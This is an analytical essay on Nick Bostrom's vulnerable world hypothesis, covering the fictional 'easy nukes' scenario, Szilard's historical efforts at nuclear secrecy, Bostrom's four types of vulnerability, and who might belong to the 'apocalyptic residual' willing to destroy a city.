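# Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual: the argument that a few destructive people could make civilization unstable

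## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a paper that circulated in 2018 and was published in a journal in 2019. He illustrated it with a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. The danger comes from what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the small fraction of people who would carry out a massively destructive act even if they would suffer badly for it. Bostrom argues that if enough people could destroy a city, the tiny share willing to do it could ruin a civilization.

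### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. The balls are possible ideas, discoveries and inventions. Most drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and the rest are shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent something.

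History offers no clear example of a civilization destroyed by its own invention. Bostrom lists peoples ruined by other people's inventions. European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, and the better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction. His closest examples of self-destruction are local. On one account, the inhabitants of Easter Island and Mesa Verde cut down their own forests and then suffered environmental collapse, but he does not count them as civilizations destroyed by their own inventions. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about the balls still in the urn, since the inventions of the next century may be quite unlike those of the last ten thousand years.

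In the simple form of the metaphor, every color is a complete surprise. Bostrom concedes that this is unrealistic and suggests amendments. The balls might have textures that correlate with their colors, which would give some warning before a ball is drawn. Such clues matter for policy because without them nobody could sensibly choose to slow down one line of research and speed up another. Elastic bands might connect some of the balls, so that one discovery brings others with it. The single hand also becomes a crowd of prospectors, all reaching in at once for money, fame and citations. Bostrom uses "technology" very broadly, so an ideology or a way of organizing institutions could in principle be a black ball.

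### The hypothesis stated exactly

In terms of the urn metaphor, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

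That last phrase is his name for the kind of world order that exists now. It has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to rule out an illegal act by an individual or small group, even an act that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism exists for solving worldwide coordination problems, least of all where governments believe that their vital security interests are at stake.
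- Diverse motivations. The world contains a large number of actors, both people and states, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power, status or comfort. A few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

In international relations theory, "anarchy" refers to the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom uses the word more broadly, pointing out that there is also a degree of anarchy inside even the best-run countries, because every state tries to prevent murder and murders still happen. A society can survive that failure rate at present, but it might not if each failure destroyed a city.

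"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts longer than a decade. With a little over eight billion people alive, 15 percent is roughly 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that 15 percent is more than double the share of humanity that the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War together killed. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

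This would be a terrible event but far short of extinction, and Bostrom chose that threshold deliberately. He considered a stricter version, the "existential-risk" vulnerable world hypothesis, which would require human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. He set it aside because he wanted to know whether the consequences of leaving the world order as it is would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to changing it drastically, and they could be that bad without causing extinction. Someone deeply suspicious of government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Similarly, someone who values national sovereignty might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

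Defining the hypothesis in terms of devastation means that it no longer quite matches the black-ball metaphor. A black ball destroys the civilization that draws it, but a civilization could recover from devastation. The lower threshold also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. With easy nukes, for example, a few hundred ruined cities might well meet the threshold while leaving billions of people alive.

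Other parts of the definition are less precise than the threshold. Bostrom attaches no probability to "extremely likely", and he does not say in general what counts as exiting the default condition "sufficiently", because that depends on the technology in question. He also gives no date for "at some point", so a long run of harmless inventions could lower a reasonable person's confidence in the hypothesis but could never refute it.

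The word "unless" in the hypothesis allows for what Bostrom calls stabilization, which means changing the world order so that an existing vulnerability does not lead to catastrophe. The hypothesis is therefore not a prediction of doom. A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous technique. It closes if an affordable defense arrives or society loses the ability to use the technique, and otherwise it stays open permanently.

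Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable "to be at all confident that VWH is false". He claims that the paper's concepts are useful for bringing important considerations to the surface, and says that those considerations need further analysis before they could settle any policy. A reader who wants to dismiss the hypothesis still has to give grounds for confidence that no technology of the kind it describes exists, and it is hard to see what those grounds would be.

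### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes illustrates one way in which a world could be vulnerable. Bostrom distinguishes four, according to who does the damage and why.

A Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes") exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology can qualify by making moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. The people who cause the damage have very unusual motives, and the danger comes from how many people have acquired the means.

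In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors, usually states, have both the ability and the incentive to devastate civilization. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side attacked first might then have escaped retaliation, and mutual fear could have started a war that neither side wanted.

In a Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming"), many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating even though no single actor can do much harm. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than Earth's, so that ordinary driving and electricity use would heat it by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.

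A Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets") is an accident in which well-meaning, properly coordinated people go ahead with a technology that carries a hidden risk, because they wrongly believe that its benefits outweigh its harms. The nickname refers to a scenario in which a particle accelerator sets off a reaction that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but expert miscalculation is a more realistic worry. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield six megatons, and it yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

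Only Type-1 depends on the apocalyptic residual. Ordinary motives such as fear, profit and convenience drive both Type-2 cases, and Type-0 requires no ill will. Someone could therefore reject the easy-nukes argument and still accept the vulnerable world hypothesis because of climate or war. Likewise, evidence that arms races are dangerous does not show that a handful of destructive individuals could bring down civilization. Bostrom's remarks on artificial intelligence illustrate why the types should be kept separate. The danger he describes at most length, a race to build superintelligent machines, is a Type-2a problem and involves no apocalyptic residual. In that race, a leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to someone more reckless.

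### Publication history

The paper appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019 and is usually cited with that year, but it was already public as a working paper in November 2018. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong date the hypothesis to 2019 in their reference entry, but they also list responses from November 2018 by the economist Robin Hanson and the journalist Kelsey Piper. In the published version, Bostrom still writes that seventy-three years have passed since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which was correct in 2018.

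Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe later wrote a popular version for the online magazine *Aeon*. It appeared in February 2021, though some references wrongly date it to 2022. The LessWrong entry gives 12 February 2021, the article directory Longform lists it under the same month, and the audio edition, Curio's *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), is dated 18 February.

*How vulnerable is the world?*, the essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe, differs from the journal version in ways that can mislead a reader who knows only the essay. It omits the accidental type, one of the four, and defines a black ball as a technology that "invariably" destroys its inventors, without the journal's "or by default". The journal definition is better, because if destruction were invariable, no change in policing or governance could prevent it, and the second half of the essay, which is about such changes, would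 have no purpose.

### Forerunners

The worry that science might end civilization is much older than the urn metaphor. The philosopher Bertrand Russell raised it in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima. According to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1945), he said that atomic bombs would soon be "much more destructive and very much cheaper to produce", and he correctly predicted that an atomic explosion might be used to trigger a far larger one by fusing hydrogen. He then asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself.

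This comes close to Bostrom's question, and the LessWrong contributors call the speech "arguably" an early expression of the hypothesis. But Russell was worried about war between governments and did not discuss lone individuals in the speech. He dismissed prohibitions on paper as unenforceable and wanted an international body with sole control of atomic weapons and enough strength to fight a great power. In Bostrom's terms, that is a remedy for a Type-2a vulnerability.

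Bill Joy, a computer scientist, raised a similar concern about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that for the first time accidents and abuses were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups" (the passage is reproduced on a University of Washington course page). These people would need only knowledge, not large facilities or rare raw materials. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Apart from the accidents, his description nearly matches that of a Type-1 technology.

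Three years later the astronomer Martin Rees published a book on the same theme, titled *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. A columnist in the South China Morning Post quotes its best-known estimate, that the odds of present civilization surviving the century are "no better than 50-50". In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, however, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003) expected many readers to remember earlier predicted apocalypses that never came.

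Rees (2003) summarized the argument in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article that appeared shortly before the book. He imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one person's irrationality or error would be enough to kill everybody. There would always be embittered loners, he wrote, and even one might be too many. But he added that such an extreme situation might be too unstable ever to arise, like a very high house of cards. Long before that point, he thought, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day, and repeated attacks that nobody could prevent might make society corrode and regress.

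So the central intuition of easy nukes was in print well before 2018, although Bostrom's reference list includes none of these three writers. The LessWrong contributors judge that earlier versions of the hypothesis lacked precise definition and rigorous analysis, and these texts support that judgment. Bostrom set a threshold for devastation, under which the slow corrosion that Rees feared would count if world output fell by more than half for over a decade. He also separated destruction that becomes too easy from destruction that becomes too tempting, a distinction Russell had no need to make when only governments could build the bomb. Finally, he made the danger depend on the state of the world as well as on the technology, so the same invention could be fatal under one system of policing and governance and survivable under another.

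## The easy-nukes story, step by step

Bostrom sets the story in the 1930s and centers it on a real physicist, Leo Szilard. He follows the historical record up to a point and then changes one fact about physics, so most steps of the story can be compared with real events.

### The one changed fact

The story begins with real history, as Bostrom retells it. On the morning of 12 September 1933, Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, and while walking he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reacting nucleus releases particles that set off reactions in others.

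In 1933 Szilard was a long way from a bomb. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed the next seven years from the physicists' papers and later interviews. Szilard knew of no element that would sustain the reaction, and leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. A workable chain reaction required fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, which physicists discovered only at the end of 1938. A bomb then turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce.

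Bostrom changes this last fact. In his version, Szilard realizes that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass. The recipe is arbitrary, as long as the ingredients are widely available and the steps are easy. In the talk *How civilization could destroy itself*, Bostrom used baking sand in a microwave oven instead.

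American government advisers had considered nearly the same possibility in March 1946, while working out how to put atomic energy under international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material", protecting the world against its misuse would be "vastly more difficult". The advisers did not have to plan for this case because physics ruled it out. Only very light and very heavy nuclei release energy on a large scale, and uranium is the only natural substance that can keep a chain reaction going.

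### Asking physicists to keep quiet

In the story, Szilard sees at once that he must keep his discovery secret and that others will soon make it too. He can ask the physicists most likely to stumble on it to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the dangerous idea. Bostrom thinks Szilard will fail either way, because general progress in physics will eventually put the idea within reach of any inventive science student.

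The real Szilard faced this dilemma with a much less dangerous secret. He patented his chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. His colleagues were unenthusiastic. Some suspected that he wanted the patent for money, and most found secrecy alien to science. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he raised his worry and got the answer "Nuts!" from Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University.

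On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, mainly to warn him that a cable about secrecy might follow. He made no definite request, but to explain why secrecy might matter, he had to write that a chain reaction could lead to bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". In asking for discretion, he was telling a competitor which experiment to do, although Joliot's group was already working on fission. He also admitted that American physicists were discussing the subject fairly widely.

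The French group heard nothing more for weeks, found that fission does release neutrons, and published. Szilard's circle tried again at the end of March. Several American laboratories agreed to hold back papers, and leading British physicists promised support. Joliot refused. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first, and doubted that such an unusual pact would hold. He had also learned that an American news service had already told the press about related work in Washington. Later in April he wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory that could do the research. In the easy-nukes story, an agreement would soon have to cover every school with a physics classroom.

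Soon after this failure, on 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, its publication set off officially supported research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

So far the history supports Bostrom, but the next year fits his argument less well, because physicists did keep an important secret. In 1940 Fermi lost his temper but agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so would work in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and tried to build a reactor with heavy hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to delay a paper that amounted to directions for making plutonium. By that summer a committee under the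 physicist Gregory Breit was vetting all American papers on fission, with no government involvement. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

They had advantages that the Szilard of the story lacks. War in Europe had persuaded people to accept censorship they had rejected six months earlier. Building an atomic bomb also required a series of discoveries, so withholding two or three could delay a rival who knew the rest. And the rival was a government in a race, for whom a delay of a few years could mean defeat. In the easy-nukes story, one sentence reveals the whole method, and a delay only postpones the first explosion.

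Lack of knowledge was a small part of the real obstacle to building atomic weapons. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) estimated that releasing the technical information needed for public debate about its plan might save as much as a year for a nation that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons within five years. It would not help a person who had none of these, since he could not build the bomb anyway. Bostrom's change to the physics removes the other obstacles, so only secrecy would stop people from building the bomb.

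Silence has its own risks, because someone who doesn't know what the secret is can publish it innocently. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published their observation of neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. They had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission.

### Banning the research

In the story, as in history, Szilard next confides in Albert Einstein, and the two write to President Franklin Roosevelt. The real letter was dated 2 August 1939, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it that October. The immediate result was a committee that did very little. When Szilard raised the question of secrecy in April 1940, the only suggestion came from an admiral attending as an observer, who thought the scientists might censor themselves.

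In reality, once the American government acted in earnest, it launched the Manhattan Project and built the bomb as fast as it could. The Soviet Union tested its own four years after the war. In Bostrom's story, the government instead attempts a ban, which is an optimistic assumption. A ban would be the sensible policy, since no country could stay ahead for long with a weapon that anybody can make. But officials would have to understand this before they gave in to the temptation to build their own stockpile.

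The ban covers all nuclear physics outside high-security government facilities. It faces enormous legal and political resistance, and the government cannot answer its critics by explaining what the ban is for. If it passes anyway, universities close their physics departments, and groups of unemployed physicists wonder what the danger could be. Some of them work it out. A few tell their friends in order to look clever, and somebody publishes on principle, believing that people have a right to know or that the ban is useless. Something similar happened in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The writer, Howard Morland, presented the article as an attack on secrecy itself. Meanwhile, careless employees leak the secret, spies report it home, and foreign scientists discover it independently.

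Bostrom gives the general principle in a note. If *n* people know a secret and each has an independent probability *p* of revealing it, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. For example, if 300 physicists each have a 1 percent chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is about 95 percent. Real physicists influence one another, so their choices are not fully independent. A strong shared norm could therefore hold for longer than the formula implies, but it would not restrain a scientist abroad who had never heard of it.

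### Confiscating the materials

If the government cannot contain the knowledge, it might try to remove the ingredients. It cannot remove metal, because almost everything in a modern society depends on it. It could ban glassmaking and seize window panes, but broken glass would still be scattered across the landscape. It could collect batteries and magnets, but some people would hide theirs before the police arrived.

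Nobody would accept any of this because of a warning alone. Bostrom thinks the political will would probably appear after mushroom clouds had risen over a few cities. In the story, that is too late for the government. Before the first explosion, it might still be able to hide the fact that the bomb can be made, but then it cannot tell the public why it needs drastic powers. The public will grant those powers after the explosion, when everyone already knows the secret.

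### Two endings

In both endings some people use the bomb. Bostrom mentions nihilists, extortionists, people bent on revenge, and others who just want to see what would happen. (How many such people there are is the subject of later sections.)

He calls the first ending the optimistic one. Many cities are destroyed, people flee the rest, and fallout ruins more places. Society survives without electricity or glass. The authorities punish possession of forbidden materials harshly, for example by executing offenders on the spot. They enforce the rules with paid informants, frequent home raids and continuous digital monitoring, although it is unclear what would power the monitoring. In their slightly milder retelling, Bostrom and van der Merwe replace summary execution with indefinite detention.

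In the pessimistic ending, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, followed by famine and disease. The fighting may end only when society has declined so far that nobody can put together a bomb and a delayed detonator from the scrap of ruined cities. Even then, survivors would remember how to make the bombs and pass the knowledge on, so the danger would return as soon as their descendants relearned how to make sheet glass and generate current. If they forgot the method, a revival of nuclear physics would uncover it again. Leftover bombs could also keep the world vulnerable after everyone had lost the ability to build new ones.

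### What the story stipulates and what it infers

A reader cannot object to the physics of an imaginary world, but can object to what people do in it. Bostrom simply lays down four things:

- The materials are everywhere, and ordinary life depends on them.
- Making the bomb takes little skill once the method is known.
- One person, or a small group, can make and use a bomb without help from anyone else.
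- No affordable defense exists.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Ruining a civilization might still take hundreds of bombs, but the bombers would never have to meet or agree on anything.

Everything else is inference about people and institutions, some of it much better supported than the rest. The strongest inference is that the secret would get out, since it was hard to organize silence in 1939 even among a few laboratories whose members mostly knew one another and feared the same enemy. The failure of confiscation follows almost directly from the first stipulation. Somebody would very plausibly use the bomb, but the story contains no evidence of how many people would, and the scale of the disaster depends on that number. The two endings are the weakest part. Societies might adapt in ways that Bostrom does not describe, for example by settling permanently in small, scattered towns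 that would make poor targets. That would be a terrible loss and might well count as devastation by his economic threshold, but it need not involve summary executions or civil war.

### Changing one stipulation at a time

**A rare ingredient.** In the actual world, nuclear weapons require a rare ingredient, which removes almost all of the danger from individuals. Nobody believes that any non-state group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon. The 1946 advisers explained that uranium is convenient to control because it occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, had little commercial use at the time, and cannot be replaced by anything else. Thorium can help produce bomb material, but only if the maker already has uranium. An ingredient that was scarce but present in every household would be much harder to police.

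The scarcity of fissile material does not remove the danger from governments. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that where nations ran their own power reactors, no system of inspection could give reasonable security against diversion of plutonium to weapons. The scarcity also may not last. Bostrom singles out laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, as research to discourage, because any technique that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes fissile material easier to produce.

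**A slow build.** Suppose that the materials stay common but each bomb takes a year of patient work. This would discourage people who act in a rage, and it would give others time to think better of it or get caught. But slowness does not stop a determined person whom nobody is watching. If all the determined people started when the news broke, their bombs would go off a year later than in the original story, and there would be just as many of them. (Bostrom's own slower version, which also requires a team, comes up in a later section.)

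**A detectable signature.** Suppose a half-built bomb gives off radiation that a cheap sensor can pick up from the street. Whether this helps depends on how long the signal lasts before the explosion and whether innocent activities produce the same signal. A week's warning might be enough for the police, but ten minutes rarely would be. In the original story, the preparations look like repairing a lamp, since both involve handling glass, metal and a battery. A clear signal and a slow build would together remove most of the danger if every government kept its sensors running and acted on what they detected, but either one alone would leave much of it.

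An effective, affordable defense would remove the vulnerability, but it would have to protect nearly every place where many people live and be ready soon after the discovery. Bostrom acknowledges that such protection may be impossible against nuclear weapons.

Of these changes, only the rare ingredient protects people from lone bombers without anyone having to act. Sensors and shields require preparation, and a slow build mostly helps a state that is already looking for bombers.

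### What a story like this can establish

Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". The history supports this if "lucky" means that nobody chose how difficult it would be. In the spring of 1939, Niels Bohr doubted very much that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and Joliot's group was thinking of bombs that would need tons of natural uranium. Within about a year, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain had worked out that enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb. Bombs proved easier to make than leading physicists had thought, but still far too hard for any private person.

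The claim is weaker if "lucky" means that easy nukes nearly happened. Glass and ordinary metals lack the very heavy nuclei that sustain a chain reaction, and a world where they exploded would need quite different nuclear physics. In such a world, lightning would presumably have set off nuclear explosions long before anyone invented the battery. Bostrom similarly concedes, about his climate example, that human civilization could probably never have arisen on a planet so sensitive to carbon dioxide. The story therefore describes something that 1930s physicists could not yet rule out, even though it could not easily have been true.

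Because the story is invented, it also cannot show that a comparable technology is waiting to be discovered. It does show that, in the case of nuclear weapons, human safety rested partly on a physical fact that nobody chose, and that the institutions of the time had no good second line of defense if the weapons had been easy to make. Anyone who thinks present institutions would do better has to say which of the failed responses would now work. The first of them, keeping the secret, has become harder now that people can publish anonymously to the whole world in seconds.

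## Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual

How bad things get in the easy-nukes scenario depends on how many people would use the bomb. Estimating that number requires first deciding who belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and Bostrom describes the group in different ways that don't cover the same people.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

Bostrom gives the narrow definition in his account of the semi-anarchic default condition, where he describes the residual as actors who would behave in ways that "destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". Read literally, this covers only people who would bring down civilization as a whole, even if it meant their own death or ruin.

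Bostrom's description is broader when he explains Type-1 vulnerabilities. He argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that, for any action, however imprudent, immoral or self-defeating, some residual fraction of humans would choose to take it. Bostrom and van der Merwe call this fraction the "apocalyptic residual" and leave out the condition about great personal sacrifice. Bostrom is about as broad in the talk *How civilization could destroy itself*, where he says that some people would use the destructive power "for whatever reason" and cities would get destroyed.

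The easy-nukes argument requires only the broad version of the apocalyptic residual. A man who blows up a city because he hates its government may still want the rest of civilization to carry on, including the country he plans to escape to. If several hundred strangers do the same that month, civilization is devastated, even though their attacks might horrify him. The bombers do not have to coordinate or share a goal, and none of them has to want that outcome.

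The two definitions are consistent if "in ways that destroy civilization" describes the combined effect of such acts, whatever each person intends. Bostrom may well have meant this. Still, it is clearer to say that in the easy-nukes case the residual consists of everyone who would destroy a city if it were easy, even if they would suffer greatly for it. On this definition, showing that hardly anybody wants civilization to end would not refute the argument. Nor is it enough to support the argument by pointing out that somebody will commit any given immoral act, because most immoral acts are much less terrible than destroying a city.

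Writers who study would-be destroyers of the world often define them more strictly. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates such people's aims from their motives and distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, setting off worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. A man who hates one city has none of these aims. Under an earlier and even stricter test by Torres, described in the forum essay *who shapes global risk*, an apocalyptic agent is anyone who would press a button that instantly killed all humans. The essay points out that this excludes most conventional terrorists. A rebel who wants to free his people, for example, would have no reason to press the button, because it would kill them too.

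That rebel might still destroy the capital of a foreign power that arms his government. The button test therefore suits a technology that kills everyone in a single use, such as an unstoppable engineered plague, but it would badly undercount the dangerous people in a world of easy nukes.

### What might move someone to do it

Bostrom lists six motives: ideological hatred, nihilistic destructiveness, revenge for perceived injustices, extortion, delusions or mental illness, and curiosity. The *Aeon* essay's shorter list omits mental illness and curiosity, although its version of the story still includes people who want "to see what would happen".

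People driven by ideological hatred usually have a target, such as a nation or a religion. They want to destroy the enemy's cities and keep their own, so they fit the broad definition much better than the narrow one. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) describes two kinds of exception: apocalyptic terrorists who believe the world must be destroyed to be saved, and possible future ecoterrorists who regard human extinction as necessary to save the biosphere.

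Nihilistic destructiveness comes closest to the narrow definition. Torres's example is the school shooter who simply wants to kill as many people as possible before dying. Such a person has already accepted death, the harshest penalty a court could impose, so the threat of punishment would not deter him.

Revenge is a more puzzling motive for destroying a city, because a person who wants to punish an employer or a former spouse gains little from killing a million bystanders. He would belong to the residual only if he blamed the whole city or was so angry that he no longer cared who else died. Many people who would murder for revenge would presumably not go that far.

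The extortionist is the hardest person on Bostrom's list to classify, because he wants money or concessions and would usually prefer to get them without setting anything off.

Delusion changes what a person thinks he is doing. Someone might believe that the explosion will drive out demons, or that the city is already empty. He would not recognize himself in a description of people who choose to do terrible things at high personal cost, because he sees neither the harm nor the cost. (Nearly all people with mental illnesses would of course never do anything of the kind.)

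A person who is shockingly indifferent to others could set off such a weapon out of curiosity, even without ill will. This motive matters more when the method is easy, because someone might spend an afternoon with a battery and two panes of glass just to see what would happen, while nobody would spend years enriching uranium for that reason.

The list of motives leaves out moral conviction. Torres discusses negative utilitarianism, the view that the ultimate aim of morality is to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this view seems to call for the destruction of humanity, since people who do not exist cannot suffer. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the theory. Torres worries that somebody might instead accept the conclusion and act on it once individuals can get powerful weapons.

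Bostrom does not estimate how common any of these motives is. The list supports only the claim that people could commit the same act for many unrelated reasons, which makes the residual hard to eliminate. Settling every political grievance in the world would still leave people motivated by delusion or curiosity. But a long list of motives is not evidence that many people would act on them. Each motive might be common yet almost never strong enough to make someone destroy a city.

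### How the residual depends on the act and its cost

Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual depends on the act being considered. In a given population, the residual for murder is much smaller than the residual for vandalism, and the residual for destroying a city is smaller again. The residual for killing everyone on Earth would presumably be smaller still, because rebels, avengers and extortionists all want somebody to survive.

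The size of the residual also depends on what attackers personally risk. A bomb with a timer lets its maker leave town, so it will attract people who would never use one that had to be set off by hand. Harsh punishment and a high chance of arrest should shrink the residual, but Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. The "undeterrable" part of the residual, which he thinks could plausibly be more than one person in a million, would still attack.

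The residual can also change over time. Bostrom thinks his claim is especially plausible for a "culturally salient affordance", an action that everybody knows is available. He says bombing a city would become one everywhere after the first attack. People who had never thought of it would then see it on the news. Some of them would plausibly imitate it, though the sight of a ruined city might deter others.

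Bostrom's universal claim, that for any possible act there is someone who would perform it, is less secure than it sounds. Some acts must be so burdensome and pointless that none of the roughly eight billion people alive would perform them, and human diversity alone does not guarantee that someone would destroy a city. Bostrom's fuller argument is that any randomly selected person has "some small but appreciable chance" of being motivated to do it, and that hundreds of bombers then follow almost automatically from the law of large numbers. This depends heavily on the chance being appreciable. If it were one in a hundred billion, we should expect no bombers.

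### The comparison with hackers

Bostrom comes closest to giving evidence for his list of motives in a note about malicious hackers, who show many of the same motives. Some have been willing to extort money by cutting off a city's ability to provide vital services, as in the 2018 attack on Atlanta, which he cites. Others seem to have caused economic damage out of political ideology or curiosity.

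He acknowledges that cyberattacks today are far less destructive than nuclear weapons, and that the set of people willing to use or threaten nuclear weapons "is surely much smaller" than the set of malicious hackers. He claims only that the social and psychological factors may be similar.

A hacker who locks a city's computers can offer to unlock them, and his victims usually survive. He works at a distance, often from another country, with a fair chance of never being identified. Someone who has no trouble doing this might find it impossible to kill a million people. Hackers do show that when a harmful act becomes cheap and easy, people with no connection to one another take it up for quite different reasons, as the easy-nukes story assumes. But we can learn very little from hacking about how steeply the number of people willing to act falls as the harm grows.

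### Willing people and able people

Bostrom's argument requires the residual to have "a large enough intersection with the set of empowered actors", the people who have the knowledge, materials and opportunity to use the technology. A willing person who cannot get a bomb poses no nuclear threat. In the easy nukes scenario, nearly every adult is empowered, so the overlap is practically the whole residual. With real nuclear weapons, the overlap is tiny, however many people might like to destroy a city.

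Even with real nuclear weapons, the group of people able to use them is larger than it looks. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who claims that for a significant part of the Cold War the authority to launch was delegated several levels down the American chain of command. The number of officers physically able to launch was necessarily larger still. During the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup's leaders at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. So the set of people who can use a weapon may change within a day, even without new technology.

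The size of the overlap also depends on how willingness and ability are related. Suppose one person in a hundred thousand would release a deadly virus and two thousand laboratory workers know how. If the workers were a random sample of humanity, the expected number of willing workers would be 0.02, which means about a one in fifty chance that there is even one. But years of training might filter out violent or disturbed people, making the overlap smaller. It would be larger if determined people trained for the job because it offers access.

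This is why Bostrom sees some value in screening while a dangerous technology is new and only specialists can use it. Once anyone can use it, there is no small group to screen. The United States already requires institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess whether employees are suitable before giving them access. Bostrom notes that countries don't coordinate globally, so a bad actor can look for one with laxer rules. He adds that the existing arrangements still emphasize access to biological samples, although information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

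### Some hard cases

An extortionist who hopes never to detonate his bomb still belongs to the residual if he would carry out his threat against a city that refused to pay. If he is bluffing, he does not belong to it, though he may cause a panic. This difference may not last long in a world of easy nukes. Anybody could make the threat, so a city could not pay everyone who did, and an extortionist might have to destroy something first to show that he was not bluffing.

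The residual can include people in a temporary crisis, because Bostrom's word "would" doesn't specify when. Someone might be willing to destroy a city during one terrible week and be appalled by the idea for the rest of his life. If a bomb takes an afternoon to make, that week is long enough to make one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are in this state at any given moment and that each crisis lasts a week. There would be about 5,200 such crises a year. A count on a single day would miss nearly all of them, and so would a background check that looked only for lasting traits.

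Suppose a student thinks the recipe is a hoax, tries it to prove his point, and destroys his city. He is outside the residual on either definition, because he did not choose to destroy anything. He does not fit the accidental type of vulnerability (Type-0) very well either, because people in a Type-0 case have given the technology an ordinary amount of scrutiny and he has given it none. Enough careless people like him could ruin a civilization, so the typology has a small gap. The gap may not matter much in practice, because careless people can respond to a clear warning, and the first explosion would show them that the recipe works.

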